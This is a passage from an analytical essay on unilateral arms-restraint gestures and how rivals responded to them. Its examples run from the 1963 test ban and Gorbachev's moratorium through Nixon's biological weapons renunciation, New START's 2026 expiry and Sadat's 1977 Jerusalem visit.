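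The treaty also shows how much depended on independent observation. Negotiators had argued for years about how often foreign inspectors could visit the site of a suspicious tremor. The Americans came down from 20 visits a year to 8 or 10, and Kennedy would have considered 5 or 6. The Soviets offered 2 or 3 and refused to go higher. Khrushchev later explained in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". The treaty avoided the dispute by leaving out underground tests, which are the hardest to tell apart from earthquakes, and banning only tests that each side could monitor from outside the other's territory.

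That omission also limited the treaty's effect. Underground testing became routine, and the treaty did more to move the superpowers' tests underground than to slow their competition. Burr and Montford conclude that it made it easier for the superpowers to develop new weapons. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had made continued testing a condition of their support. France and China kept testing in the atmosphere, but the treaty was still a great success for public health because it removed most of the fallout.

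Etzioni thought the exchange of gestures faded by the end of 1963 partly because it had gone too well. Western hopes were exceeding what the administration wanted to deliver, West Germany was complaining, and an election year was coming. Osgood's rules deal at length with a rival who fails to respond, but they contain much less guidance for an initiator who becomes nervous because the rival responded.

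### Gorbachev's test halt and his troop cuts

On August 6, 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, Mikhail Gorbachev began a moratorium on all Soviet nuclear tests, which he extended several times. The United States carried out more than 20 tests during the moratorium, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, three weeks after the first American test of that year.

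Gorbachev's halt to nuclear testing followed Osgood's advice more closely than most unilateral gestures. He announced it in advance, invited the United States to join, and continued for nearly 19 months even though it did not. In the summer of 1986 he also let American scientists working with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, so outsiders could check from close by whether testing had stopped.

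The Reagan administration had little doubt that the Soviet Union had stopped testing. But officials objected that Moscow had accelerated its tests before the halt, as it had in 1958, and that the United States still needed tests to modernise its arsenal and study missile defence. They also distrusted Soviet conduct under the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. According to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, the treaty was stuck in the Senate amid arguments over Soviet cheating. Instead of joining the halt, the administration invited Soviet experts to Nevada to measure an American explosion.

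The moratorium failed even though no one disputed that the Soviet Union was observing it. Reagan's government preferred to keep testing whether or not the Soviet Union did, and more evidence of Soviet restraint could not change that preference. In Jervis's terms, Washington ranked DC (defecting while the other side cooperates) above CC (mutual cooperation), at least on nuclear tests. The gesture had some effect in Congress, where the House of Representatives voted in August 1986 to cut off money for all but the smallest tests, though the measure never became law.

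Gorbachev gave up much more in his next major gesture. At the United Nations on December 7, 1988, he announced that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 people within two years, without asking for anything in exchange. It would disband six tank divisions stationed in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, and remove 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery pieces and 800 combat aircraft from its forces in Europe.

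NATO had feared a surprise attack by those tank divisions. A Soviet government planning to invade could hardly have spared them, so the cuts came close to meeting the separating condition in signalling theory. Kydd treats the end of the Cold War as a leading case of reassurance through costly signals. NATO could also watch the withdrawal, because tank divisions leaving Germany by rail are hard to hide or fake.

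Western opinion responded at once, and the New York Times compared the vision in Gorbachev's speech to Woodrow Wilson's Fourteen Points and the Atlantic Charter. George H. W. Bush's new administration responded more slowly, spending its first months reviewing policy. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, warned in January 1989 that Gorbachev might be trying to divide the West. In May, nearly six months after the gesture, Bush proposed negotiated cuts that would leave each superpower with no more than 275,000 troops in Europe, but he did not make a matching gesture of his own. In November 1990 the two alliances signed a treaty limiting conventional forces and providing for inspections.

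Both the 1988 cuts and the Western response have several competing explanations. *GRIT, Gorbachev and the end of the Cold War* (1998), which examines whether Gorbachev followed Osgood's strategy, lists two rival accounts of his policy, one that Western strength forced it on him and the other that the Soviet economy did. Either pressure would have made the cuts attractive even if the West had ignored them. A suspicious observer in 1988 could have said what Dulles said of the Soviet cuts in 1956, that Moscow only wanted the men for other work.

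Relations were also much friendlier than in 1985. The two governments had signed a treaty eliminating their intermediate-range missiles in December 1987, and Soviet troops had begun leaving Afghanistan. When Reagan was asked in Moscow in May 1988 whether he still saw an evil empire, he replied that he had been talking about another time. The troop cuts probably convinced many people who were already partly convinced. The same speech probably would not have done as much in 1985, though this can't be tested.

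### Nuclear testing since the Cold War

The Soviet halt to nuclear testing failed in 1985, but a second attempt succeeded a few years later. Gorbachev declared the new halt in October 1991, weeks before the Soviet Union collapsed. France suspended its tests in April 1992, and that October the United States adopted a moratorium, which later presidents continued. Seismometers had improved somewhat since 1985, but the bigger change was that the American government was no longer racing to outbuild a rival.

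The restraint on nuclear testing has largely held. Countries have set off more than 2,000 nuclear explosions since 1945 but fewer than 12 in the past three decades, according to United Nations officials quoted in The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). North Korea carried out the latest test in September 2017. Lendon's *Good news* (2026) reported that in January 2026 the world passed its previous record for time without a test. In November, Kommersant's *Глава ПК ОДВЗЯИ предупредил об «эффекте домино» в случае новых ядерных испытаний* still gave the 2017 test as the most recent.

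No treaty in force bars the major powers from testing nuclear weapons underground. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by 44 named countries, and nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and India. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 but gave an assurance that it would not test as long as the United States did not. Digi24's *Avertismentul Moscovei privind testele nucleare* repeats that assurance in its November 2026 report on a Russian envoy who urged all the nuclear powers to keep to their voluntary halts. The assurance is close to the pledge Kennedy made in 1963, but it covers every kind of test.

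Tests that may be too small to detect now threaten the halt in nuclear testing. In an October 2025 post quoted in TRT World's *Russia and China alarmed by US resumption of nuclear testing*, President Trump said he had ordered the Pentagon to begin testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. A week later, Vladimir Putin told his military to start preparing for tests.

Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, explained the reasoning in February 2026. He said that instruments in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 tremor on June 22, 2020, and that it was almost certainly a Chinese explosion muffled by a large underground cavity (Tandon, 2026, *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*). China called the accusation an outright lie. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found no conclusive evidence of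 a test and no unusual activity in satellite images of China's test site. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation that monitors the test ban, said his network had detected nothing that looked like a nuclear test, but that it could detect only explosions equivalent to at least 500 tonnes of TNT, about a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb.

Decoupling means exploding a bomb inside a cavity to weaken the tremor. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, described an American experiment with ordinary explosives meant to make such tests easier to recognise. Until detection improves, a government can sincerely believe that it alone is honouring a halt, and its rivals can't disprove it. But a government that breaks the halt with a large test will still be found out within hours and can expect others to follow. Floyd told Kommersant that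 a single test by a major power could set off a "domino effect". That expectation may have kept large tests from returning.

### Anti-satellite missiles

On April 18, 2022, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would no longer carry out destructive tests of missiles fired from Earth at satellites. Asia Times' *US aims to ban anti-satellite missile tests* (2022) says the United States was responding to Russia, which five months earlier had destroyed one of its own dead satellites, creating at least 1,500 trackable pieces of debris and forcing the crew of the International Space Station to take shelter. A Chinese test in 2007 had left about 3,000 pieces. The United States had shot down one of its own satellites in 2008, low enough that all the debris fell back within 40 days.

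The American pledge not to conduct destructive anti-satellite missile tests is easy to monitor because anyone with a good radar can see one. It was also easy to make, since the United States kept its missiles and, with more satellites than anyone else, had the most to gain if such tests stopped. A country that wanted to dominate space might well have made the same promise, so Moscow and Beijing could learn little about American intentions from it.

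More than 30 countries made the same pledge over the next two years, beginning with Canada and including Japan, Germany, Britain and France. Nearly all were friends of the United States, and few had built such a missile. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly endorsed the idea by 155 votes to 9. Russia and China voted against, and India, which had destroyed a satellite in 2019, abstained.

Russia and China wanted a different kind of restraint, a treaty against placing weapons in space, which they had promoted since 2008. The United States rejected it because it would do too little about ground-based missiles and because nobody could verify it, according to Common Dreams' *Accusing China of Weapon Test, Trump Pentagon Marks Outer Space* (2026). Each side was offering to limit the weapons it most feared the other having.

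No country is known to have carried out a destructive test of this kind since the pledge, but this is weak evidence that the pledge worked, because such tests were already rare. Countries other than the United States carried out three in the 15 years from 2007 to 2021. If tests continued at random at the same rate, there would be about a 40% chance of none between April 2022 and December 2026. Russia and China also had reasons to stop that were unrelated to the American example, since debris endangers their own satellites and crews.

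The broader competition has meanwhile continued in other ways. In September 2026, the US Air Force secretary acknowledged for the first time that the United States had weapons in orbit. In late October, China tested an anti-satellite weapon about 200 miles up. CBS News' *Pentagon confirms China tested a space weapon* cites reports that the test created no dangerous field of debris. If so, it would probably not have broken the American pledge even if China had signed up to it. CBS also cites German reports, which NATO had not confirmed, that Russia was about to launch a satellite carrying a nuclear weapon.

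### Loudspeakers on the Korean border

North Korea stopped broadcasting noise across the border within a day of South Korea halting its own loudspeaker broadcasts. For a year, the South had broadcast news, criticism of the ruling Kim family and pop music from 24 fixed and 16 mobile loudspeakers, and the North had replied with the sounds of howling animals and scraping metal. President Lee Jae-myung, newly elected on a promise to lower tensions, ordered the South's broadcasts to stop at 2 p.m. on June 11, 2025. KBS World's *El Ejército suspende la emisión de propaganda por altavoces en la frontera* (2025) reported that the government called the halt temporary while it waited to see whether the North would do the same. South Korean monitors last heard the North's noise on the night of June 11.

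Lee gave up little by ending the broadcasts. The Dong-Ilbo's *South Korea ends loudspeaker broadcasts to ease tensions* (2025) reported that the mobile speakers had been silent since earlier in the year because the troops were tired, and that the North had sent no rubbish-filled balloons since November 2024. People living near the border also badly wanted quiet. The North gave up even less, if South Korean officials were right that it made its noise to drown out the southern broadcasts. It would have had no reason to continue once those stopped, so its silence on June 12 may reflect convenience more than good will.

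In August Lee also dismantled the fixed speakers, and this time the North did not reciprocate. The South Korean military thought it saw the North taking down some of its own speakers, but Kim Yo-jong, the sister and chief spokesperson of the North's leader, Kim Jong-un, said the North had never removed any. In July she had already dismissed the switch-off, saying the South had merely stopped something it should never have started, and had ruled out talks.

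Relations then got worse over a separate issue, the border, where the North had been laying mines and building fences since 2024. South Korea's military says in KJZZ's *North Korea says it will resume propaganda broadcasts across border* (2026) that northern soldiers crossed the border 50 times in 2026 while doing this work, and that it responded with warning broadcasts and shots. On September 21 a mine wounded three South Korean soldiers. Seoul blamed the North, which denied it. The North has not answered a southern proposal for military talks on where the border runs, according to The Korea Times' *S. Korea urges NK to stop border escalation acts* (2026).

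On October 21 Kim Yo-jong announced that North Korean loudspeakers would be operating along the whole border by the end of the month. The next day she said only that they would be on "standby". No broadcasts had begun by the end of October, and Korea JoongAng Daily's *North Korea's loudspeakers remain silent despite Kim Yo-jong's October warning* (2026) cites analysts who think the North wanted to finish its fortifications without a clash. On November 12 a South Korean official said Seoul had detected only preparations for broadcasts, according to Reuters' *South Korea sees little prospect of US-North Korea contact around APEC* (2026).

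The two Koreas had kept the border free of propaganda for 17 months while almost everything else between them deteriorated. Lim Eul-chul, a professor at Kyungnam University, said in Korea JoongAng Daily's *The North vowed to resume its loudspeaker broadcasts* (2026) that the North had turned to loudspeakers because it could not meet the warning shots with force. If he is right, both the North's silence and its threat to end it depended on what the North needed at the time and had little to do with trust in President Lee.

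### Why some gestures got an answer

All these halts were visible, at least when they began, yet rivals matched some and ignored others. Whether a rival still wanted to continue the activity explains its response better than whether it could see the halt. Eisenhower offered to stop nuclear testing only after the Americans had tested all summer. Khrushchev accepted a ban on atmospheric tests six months after his own series had ended, and North Korea stopped its broadcasts when it no longer had any from the South to drown out. By contrast, Reagan still had weapons he wanted to test, and Russia and China still wanted ways to threaten American satellites.

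This limits how much gestures can slow a competition, because a rival responds most readily when it gives up least, and its restraint then slows the competition least. Osgood could reply that exchanges of minor concessions are only meant to lead to major ones. They did for a few months in 1963, but in Korea even the second step went unanswered.

Gorbachev's troop cuts of 1988 did more to change opinion than the other gestures and also gave up the most, but they drew no immediate matching cut. Their effect on opinion fits the theory of costly signals better than it fits Osgood's view that early steps should be small. But a government has to be able to take such a large step safely. Gorbachev could remove ten thousand tanks because he still had thousands of nuclear warheads to protect the country, and he badly needed the savings.

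Having an agreement within reach also helped. When Kennedy gave his speech, talks were about to start on a treaty that needed no inspectors, and when Gorbachev announced his cuts, the two alliances were preparing to negotiate on conventional forces. Those talks produced limits that outlasted the initial good will. Eisenhower's negotiators in Geneva never found a compromise on inspections, and by 1961 only each side's reluctance to be the first to break the moratorium kept it in place.

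## What happens when rivals cannot see whether the promise is kept?

Biological weapons are much harder for a rival to observe than nuclear tests. The same fermenters can grow anthrax bacteria for a vaccine or for a bomb, a few buildings can hold a military stock, and seismometers cannot detect the work. President Richard Nixon gave up these weapons anyway in 1969. Within three years, the Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning them and decided to build the largest secret biological weapons programme any country has had.

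### Nixon's renunciation

On November 25, 1969, Nixon announced that the United States would never use biological weapons, even in retaliation, and would limit its research to defences such as vaccines. He ordered the Defense Department to plan how to dispose of its stocks, and in February 1970 he extended the ban to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. He asked for nothing in return, but he endorsed a British proposal for a treaty and hoped the example would improve relations between nations.

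Nixon's reasons for giving up germ weapons were mostly practical. A six-month review had found that they act slowly, depend on the weather and may infect the side that uses them. The United States could already deter a biological attack with nuclear weapons, as Nixon told his speechwriter William Safire. Germ weapons are also cheap, so a country with a large nuclear arsenal had good reason to discourage poorer countries from acquiring them. The public had also turned against chemical and biological weapons after nerve gas from an army test killed thousands of sheep in Utah in 1968 and American forces used tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam.

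Nixon would rather give up biological weapons while Moscow kept its own (CD, in Jervis's terms) than have both countries keep them (DD). A government with that preference can act without verification because it loses little if its rival cheats. But its restraint is also weak evidence of good will, since a hostile government with the same nuclear arsenal might reach the same decision.

The United States destroyed the stocks between 1970 and 1972, as promised, and American and foreign journalists watched. But a Senate committee disclosed in 1975 that a unit of the Central Intelligence Agency had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin against Nixon's orders.

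### A treaty and a secret programme

The Soviet Union seemed to respond to Nixon's decision. Its diplomats had insisted on banning chemical and biological weapons together, but in March 1971 they agreed to a separate biological treaty. The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 with no provision for inspections. A state that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union and the United States could each veto any action.

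By then Moscow had probably already decided to expand its own programme. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the decision to between 1969 and 1971. The Soviet Union had worked on germ weapons since 1928, but by the late 1960s the work was so unproductive that the military considered ending it, according to one of the programme's scientists. Soviet biology was still recovering from Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist whose theories Stalin and Khrushchev had imposed in place of genetics. Many generals also thought nuclear weapons had made germ weapons unnecessary.

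Yuri Ovchinnikov and General Yefim Smirnov did most to save the programme. Ovchinnikov, a biochemist with contacts in the West, feared that the Soviet Union was falling hopelessly behind in genetic engineering. He reportedly wrote to the Communist Party's Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971, arguing that the country needed the new methods for biological weapons. People who worked with him thought he cared little about weapons and mainly wanted money for biology. He is said, perhaps wrongly, to have remarked that the Central Committee would give nothing for ten new medicines but full support for one weapon. His ally Smirnov ran the existing programme and had believed in it for decades.

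The programme they won included five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and factories, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. Many of these were under Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian drug organisation. Its scientists tried to make plague bacteria resistant to antibiotics and to combine genes from different viruses.

The clearest outward sign of the Soviet biological weapons programme came by accident in 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and drifted over part of the city and six villages, killing at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and American officials who doubted the story could not disprove it. The full size of the programme emerged only when senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. President Boris Yeltsin then admitted that the programme had violated the Biological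 Weapons Convention, though Russian officials have since gone back to denying it.

The United States learned of the Soviet nuclear tests of 1961 at once, but it took nearly two decades to establish that the Soviet Union had breached the Biological Weapons Convention. Inspections might not have shortened the delay by much, because a laboratory can clean its equipment and claim that its cultures are for vaccine research. The United States made this argument in 2001 when it rejected a proposed inspection system for the convention. American and British teams visited some Soviet and Russian sites in the 1990s, but the military sites stayed closed to them.

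### Did Moscow disbelieve Nixon?

In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a delegation to former germ warfare buildings that the United States was turning into cancer laboratories. He complained that the visit was superficial. The conversion had hardly begun, so the visitors saw the buildings much as the army had left them.

A suspicious visitor could explain the empty buildings by assuming that the work had moved to universities and drug companies. Soviet weapons scientists later told Zilinskas and his co-author Milton Leitenberg that the KGB, the Soviet security service, had told them this in briefings. The United States would have closed its old laboratories just as publicly if it had been cheating in this way, so the closures were little evidence of whether it was. To rule out hidden work, Soviet inspectors would have had to search much of the country's biological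 research facilities.

American publications also encouraged suspicion. In 1970 a US Army journal led with an article on "ethnic weapons", pathogens designed to harm some populations more than others. In the Soviet Union, such an article would almost always have meant that the authorities approved of the idea, and Zilinskas thinks Soviet officers read the American one the same way.

Soviet leaders may have held different beliefs about whether the American germ weapons programme had ended. Zilinskas assumes that the heads of the intelligence services saw enough raw reporting to know that it had. Military intelligence often exaggerated American strength to help generals get money for new weapons, and lower-ranking officials could not check its claims. Nixon's decision may even have helped critics of the Soviet programme for a time, because the United States had concluded that germ weapons had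 little military use. Smirnov probably answered these critics by insisting that the Americans were lying.

The treaty may have made the critics' position worse. Because the treaty would make the programme illegal, Moscow classified it more highly than its nuclear programme. Very few officers knew it existed, so few could object.

Some historians think American intelligence added to the distrust, though this claim is contested. In *Polyakov's Run*, Raymond Garthoff (2000) argued that American intelligence used double agents, among them the Soviet general Dmitri Polyakov, to feed Moscow false reports that a secret American biological programme had continued after 1969. Garthoff noted that Soviet leaders stepped up their own work in January 1973, at about the time the reports arrived. If the aim was to make Moscow waste money, biological weapons were a bad choice of subject, because the false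 reports undermined the president's own promise.

Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the deception "a horrendous mistake" in their history of the Soviet programme, as summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. But they date it to the late 1960s and say only that it may have strengthened a belief Moscow already held. The United States had an offensive programme before November 1969, so false reports from that period could not have contradicted Nixon. Reports that arrived in 1973 came too late to explain a decision made by 1971, though they could have helped to keep the Soviet programme growing. The Soviet files that might settle the question are still closed.

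Other motives probably explain the expansion better than disbelief does. Ovchinnikov wanted to catch up in biology, Smirnov wanted to keep his programme, and the General Staff (the Soviet military's planning body) thought it was behind the United States and feared a war with China. Zilinskas suggests that contagious diseases appealed to planners as a way to kill Americans who survived a nuclear exchange. Brezhnev reportedly told the Politburo in 1971 that the Soviet Union would go along with the capitalists for a while, take their credits and technology, and continue its massive military programmes. A leader with this plan could have believed Nixon and still seen a chance to pull ahead.

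The accounts of these motives come largely from scientists who lacked the clearance to attend the meetings where high-level decisions were made. They heard about those decisions from military colleagues, sometimes in relaxed moments, and their claims about what Brezhnev or the General Staff thought are informed guesses.

The openness that came with Nixon's decision also had an unexpected drawback. In the 1970s the United States declassified many documents on its old programme, and a Soviet bomblet for spreading germs turned out to look very much like an American one.

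Nixon's gesture made a separate treaty possible, and most of the countries that joined seem to have kept it. But it did not slow the Soviet Union, the rival that mattered most to the United States. Fortunately for Nixon's policy, the United States had so many nuclear weapons that twenty years of Soviet cheating did not leave it at Moscow's mercy.

### The Soviet promise never to strike first

In June 1982, Brezhnev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would not be the first to use nuclear weapons, a promise that other states could not verify. NATO could not easily match it, because it relied on the threat of nuclear first use to offset the Warsaw Pact's larger armies. Brezhnev was therefore offering to give up an option that Moscow needed less than NATO did, and Western governments dismissed the pledge as propaganda.

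After German reunification in 1990, officials in Bonn examined the records of the East German army. They found that Warsaw Pact exercises had continued to rehearse early and heavy use of nuclear weapons in Germany after the Soviet Union pledged in 1982 not to use them first, and they concluded that the pledge had not governed military planning. The records are not conclusive, since many exercises began with NATO attacking or about to attack. Officers who plan to fire first on warning of an attack can also see their plan as defensive, though the other side would see a first strike.

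Brezhnev may well have meant what he said. General Andrian Danilevich, a senior Soviet strategist, recalled in an interview that Zilinskas quotes that Brezhnev trembled when an exercise required him to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. But Danilevich also said that Brezhnev disliked thinking about military questions and left them to his defence minister. Foreign governments had to judge both whether he was sincere and whether his promise affected the officers who made the plans. Russia dropped the pledge in 1993, when its conventional forces had become weak and it needed the option of striking first.

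China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 not to use nuclear weapons first. For decades the promise was easier to believe because China had few missiles and is thought to have stored most of its warheads separately, which would have made a surprise attack difficult. China now has more than 600 warheads by recent estimates, and the Pentagon expects it to have 1,000 by 2030. Rivals may trust the promise less as the arsenal grows.

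### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives

In autumn 1991 the two superpowers withdrew thousands of tactical nuclear weapons without a treaty or any way to count them. These weapons were built for use on or near a battlefield and included artillery shells, short-range missiles, mines and torpedoes. Many are small enough to fit in a truck, and satellites can't tell a nuclear shell from an ordinary one. In 1989 American scientists used a radiation detector to find the warhead aboard the Soviet cruiser *Slava*, but they had to be very close to it.

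President George H. W. Bush announced the American part on television on September 27, 1991. The United States would bring home and destroy all its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons (about 1,300 artillery shells and 850 missile warheads). It would also take tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines in normal times, and end the round-the-clock alert of its strategic bombers. Bush asked Moscow to do the same but did not make the American steps depend on it.

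Gorbachev answered eight days later with a promise to destroy Soviet nuclear artillery shells, mines and warheads for short-range missiles, and to remove tactical nuclear weapons from ships and submarines. He took bombers and about 500 long-range missiles off alert, and announced the test halt that has largely lasted. In January 1992, after the Soviet Union broke up, Yeltsin confirmed these promises for Russia and added to them. Russia would destroy a third of its naval tactical weapons, half of its nuclear warheads for anti-aircraft missiles and half of its tactical nuclear bombs. He offered to take the remaining bombs out of service if the United States did the same, but it kept some of its own in Europe.

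A common estimate is that the two sides withdrew about 17,000 weapons, most of them Soviet. The number is very uncertain because estimates of the Soviet tactical stock in 1991 range from about 12,000 to nearly 22,000, a gap larger than the whole American tactical arsenal at the time. Still, other evidence showed that the withdrawals were large. By May 1992 Russia had brought home the tactical weapons from all the other former Soviet republics, whose new governments had their own reasons to watch them leave. American funding for safer storage and transport also gave American officials some contact with the work, but no right to count warheads.

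Bidgood sees Bush's initiatives, like Kennedy's, as an example of GRIT. Bush acted first and in public, but he departed from Osgood's rules by opening with a very large step and telling Moscow what he hoped it would do in return.

### Why Moscow answered this time

Bush made his gesture five weeks after hardliners in Moscow tried to overthrow Gorbachev. During the coup they cut his communications, and for a few days it was unclear who controlled the Soviet nuclear forces. Several republics that had tactical nuclear weapons on their soil were declaring independence. American officials feared that some of these weapons would be stolen or seized, or end up with a new government that refused to give them back. Soviet commanders had the same fear and had already begun moving warheads out of Eastern Europe and the most unstable republics.

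So Gorbachev wanted to gather up these weapons for domestic reasons. Bush's announcement made that easier, because Gorbachev could present the withdrawal as half of an exchange between equals, when his generals might otherwise have called it a retreat. It may also have led him to include weapons on ships, which were in no danger of falling to a breakaway republic. The quick reply is the best evidence that the gesture mattered. A government acting entirely on its own would probably not have announced such a step eight days after the Americans, covering almost the same categories of weapons.

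The United States also gave up weapons it no longer needed. The reunification of Germany in 1990 had left the army's nuclear artillery with no sensible targets, because the shells could reach only friendly territory or countries leaving the Soviet bloc. General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had argued for scrapping them before the coup. The navy disliked guarding nuclear weapons at sea, and removing them freed space on its ships. As with Nixon's decision to give up germ weapons, the United States would have been better off even if the Soviet Union had done nothing.

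The receiver's aims explain most of the difference between the two cases. Neither American president could check whether Moscow was keeping its word, but Moscow had much less reason to break it in the second case. In 1971 the Soviet leadership saw something to gain by building germ weapons in secret, whereas in 1991 a secret reserve of nuclear shells would have done Gorbachev little good and could have fallen into his enemies' hands.

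Skipping verification also made the exchange faster. The two governments had signed START I, their treaty on long-range weapons, that July after nine years of negotiation. A treaty on tactical warheads would have needed inspectors inside storage bunkers, which neither military wanted. The Soviet Union dissolved three months after the exchange.

The speed of the promises caused problems later, because they had no agreed definitions, no exchange of figures and few firm deadlines. In 2004 Stephen Rademaker, an American assistant secretary of state, complained that Russia had not kept all its promises about its ground forces' weapons. The Russian foreign ministry replied that the initiatives had been gestures of good will, not obligations. By 2018 the US government was listing them among the commitments Russia was violating. Russia is usually thought to have between 1,000 and 2,000 tactical warheads,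 and in 2023 it announced that it was placing some in Belarus, three decades after withdrawing such weapons from there.

Russia's armies had meanwhile grown weaker than NATO's, so it valued tactical weapons more, just as NATO had during the Cold War. That change probably explains Russia's behaviour better than any plan in 1991 to cheat. Most of the reduction still lasted, and Russia did not rebuild anything close to the old Soviet stock. Old warheads wear out, and replacing thousands of them would have been expensive.

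### Russia's offer to keep the New START limits

No treaty ever limited short-range weapons, but treaties limited long-range ones until February 2026. New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers. It also capped launchers and bombers at 800, including those not in service. In *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992* (2018), Nikolai Sokov and William Potter listed the poor prospects for extending New START among the signs that US-Russian arms control was unravelling. The two governments extended it for five years in 2021, and its terms allowed no further extension.

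The treaty gave each side far more information than satellites could. NPR's *For the first time in decades, the U.S. and Russia have no* (2026) describes how, over 15 years, the two sides exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about the movement and status of their weapons and inspected each other's missile, bomber and submarine bases. Satellite images show the number of silos and submarines fairly well, but not how many warheads are inside a missile, which inspectors could check by having one opened.

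This system of inspections and data exchange broke down before the limits ended. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. In August 2022 Russia formally closed its sites to inspectors, and according to TASS's *FACTBOX* (2026) it blamed sanctions that kept its own inspectors from travelling to the United States. In February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty and stopped sending data. Both governments said they were still within the limits, so for its last three years the treaty was close to a pair of unverified promises. In January 2025 the State Department reported that Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit during 2024, but it could not be sure.

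In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for one more year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same, but he did not offer to bring back inspections. The offer required nothing new of Russia, and it would have helped Moscow by holding back a rival with plenty of spare capacity. American missiles carry fewer warheads than they could, and the United States has more in storage. In Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear* (2026), Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy to the UN in Geneva, accused Washington of letting the treaty lapse so it could use this reserve. Sputnik is Russian state media and the accusation is self-serving, but the United States does have the reserve.

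President Trump first called the offer a good idea. By January the Kremlin was still waiting for a formal reply, and Trump was saying "If it expires, it expires", as quoted in the Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026). On February 5, the day the treaty ended, he rejected an extension and called for a new and better agreement. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, said that a treaty with only one other nuclear power no longer made sense. In Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), he pointed to China's growing arsenal and to Russia's tactical weapons, which the promises of 1991 had reduced but no treaty had ever limited.

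The two sides may have agreed on something more limited. Jeffrey Lewis and Aaron Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two countries discussed what might come next. Those six months ended in August without a new treaty. Kommersant reported then that Washington had declined to discuss keeping the limits and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals.

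Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, for the first leaders' talks on nuclear arms since the treaty expired. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date and accepted no limits, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China still wanted the United States and Russia to make deep cuts first, as Taejun Kang reported in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control On*.

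Outsiders can't easily tell whether either country has loaded more warheads since February. Experts estimate that each had about 1,700 on its long-range forces when the treaty ended. That is compatible with the treaty's limit of 1,550, because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead however many it could carry. Adding weapons to bombers would take days or weeks, but refitting submarines would take months and refitting land-based missiles even longer. So both countries could have stayed near the old limits all year just because exceeding them is slow and expensive.

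If they have, Putin's offer had little to do with it. Washington promised nothing in response, and the offer required Russia only to continue what it said it was already doing. The year he offered ends on February 5, 2027.

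## Do leaders' visits change what rivals do?

A president's visit to a rival's capital needs no inspectors to confirm it. Because the visit binds neither side, it can affect what the rival does only by changing what people there believe or what their leaders feel able to refuse.

In some ways a visit can do more than a speech. The visitor visibly risks losing allies, office or even life. The visitor also treats the other side's government as legitimate by standing for its anthem and talking to its ministers. This matters greatly to a state whose neighbours deny its right to exist, but much less between governments that already recognise each other, as when Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026. The visitor can also speak directly to the other country's public on live television.

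### Sadat goes to Jerusalem

Egypt and Israel had fought four wars by 1977, and Israel had occupied Egypt's Sinai Peninsula since the third, in 1967. On November 9, 1977, President Anwar Sadat told the Egyptian parliament that he would go to the Knesset, Israel's parliament, for the sake of peace. According to EBSCO's *Sadat Becomes the First Arab Leader to Visit Israel*, he had discussed the idea only with his foreign minister, Ismail Fahmy, who resigned in protest.

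The Israeli cabinet had more reason to expect the offer than the public did. Minutes listed in the Israel State Archives' *No More War* (2017) show that on September 4 Prime Minister Menachem Begin told ministers about a conversation with the Romanian president, Nicolae Ceausescu, and that they discussed a message from Sadat agreeing that Egyptian and Israeli representatives should meet. Later that month Israel's foreign minister, Moshe Dayan, flew secretly to Morocco to see Hassan Tuhami, an Egyptian deputy prime minister. Accounts differ on whether Dayan indicated that Israel would return all of Sinai. If Sadat believed he had that assurance, his gesture was less unilateral than it looked.

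Israeli officials were at first cautious, if not suspicious, according to the Institute for Palestine Studies, while the newspaper Haaretz warned that Israel would look very bad if it failed to respond. The army's chief of staff, Mordechai Gur, publicly suggested that Sadat might be preparing a deception like the one before Egypt's surprise attack in 1973. Begin nevertheless sent an invitation through the American ambassador on November 15, and Sadat landed four days later.

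Sadat offered Israel recognition but gave up none of Egypt's demands. He told the Knesset that Israel must leave all the land it had taken in 1967 and accept a Palestinian state. TIME's *Man of the Year* reported that during the flight he said he wanted to knock down "the psychological wall" between the two countries. In his speech, he said this barrier was 70 percent of the whole problem. History News Network's *Forty Years Ago President Sadat Visited Israel* argues that he understood how much public opinion matters in a parliamentary democracy and set out to win over the Israeli public.

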